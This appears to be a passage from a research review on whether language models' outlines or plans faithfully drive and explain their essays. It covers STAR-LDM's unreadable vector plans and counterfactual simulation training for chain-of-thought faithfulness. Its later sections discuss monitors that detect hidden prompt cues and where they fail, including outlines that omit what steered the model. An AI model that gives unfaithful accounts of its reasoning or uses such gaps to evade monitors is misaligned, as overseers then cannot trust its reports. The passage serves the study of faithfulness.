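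This kind of training should improve adherence as well as dependence, but only for the choices that vary in the data. If the paired outlines differ in their verdicts but always put trade first, the model can still learn to start with trade without using the outline. The training also doesn't make the plan more complete, since it affects how the model uses what is in the plan. If the model learned to write its outlines from the same balanced data, it might learn to pick verdicts at random. Training the model to write only the essays, with outlines from elsewhere, would reduce that risk.

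### Plans that people cannot read

A plan can be a vector instead of words. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2025), the plan is 768 numbers that represent the meaning of the text to come. The model, STAR-LDM, reads the opening of a text, then pauses to produce a plan that suits it. It does this by diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them in about 50 steps. A small network turns the plan into eight vectors, which the model reads along with the opening as it writes the continuation.

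In training, the plan comes from the real continuation, with varying amounts of random noise added. The plan therefore contains information that the opening does not, so using it can help the model predict the continuation. After the opening "I went to the carnival and", a plan made from a story about winning a fish raised the probability of words such as "ring toss" and "gold fish".

Lovelace and colleagues used small classifiers to push the plan towards negative sentiment or away from toxic language, and the text shifted the same way. This is good evidence that the text depends on the plan, at least for broad properties. But the model can still see the opening, so it can base other choices directly on that.

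In writing final sentences for short stories, STAR-LDM beat the larger GPT-2 XL in more than 70 per cent of a judge model's comparisons on coherence and common sense. But STAR-LDM had further training on about 16 billion tokens of web text, so some of the gain may come from that training and not from the plans. It also builds on GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, and the method may work differently in a modern model writing a long essay.

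The main drawback for this purpose is that nobody can read the plan as an outline. A probe might recover the verdict from the 768 numbers, or another model might translate them into headings, but the translation would be a separate text whose accuracy would also need testing. STAR-LDM's plan can control the text, and a program could measure how closely the text matches it, but a reader can't learn from the plan why the essay opposes closure.

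### Plans that let a reader predict the model

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to give accurate accounts of their reasoning. They reward a reasoning trace if another model can use it to predict what the first model would answer when the input changes. To apply this to outlines, one would show a reader the outline for a shopkeeper's essay and ask what the model would have recommended to a cyclist. An outline that gives the user's shop as a reason would make the prediction easier, so the reward would encourage the model to include all the causes of its recommendation.

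The method raised the accuracy of monitors, which try to detect when a cue in the prompt has influenced the answer, by 35 percentage points. The gain was only 2 points for more general changes to the input. The improvement for cues that push a model towards an answer also did not carry over to cues that push it away from one. After such training, a model's outline might therefore show that the user's shop counted in favour of keeping the street open, but not that a remark in the prompt had steered the model away from recommending closure.

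Predictions can also improve without the essay depending on the outline. An outline could accurately describe the shop's influence even if the model takes the essay's verdict from the prompt rather than the outline, so a developer who wants both properties would have to train and test for each.
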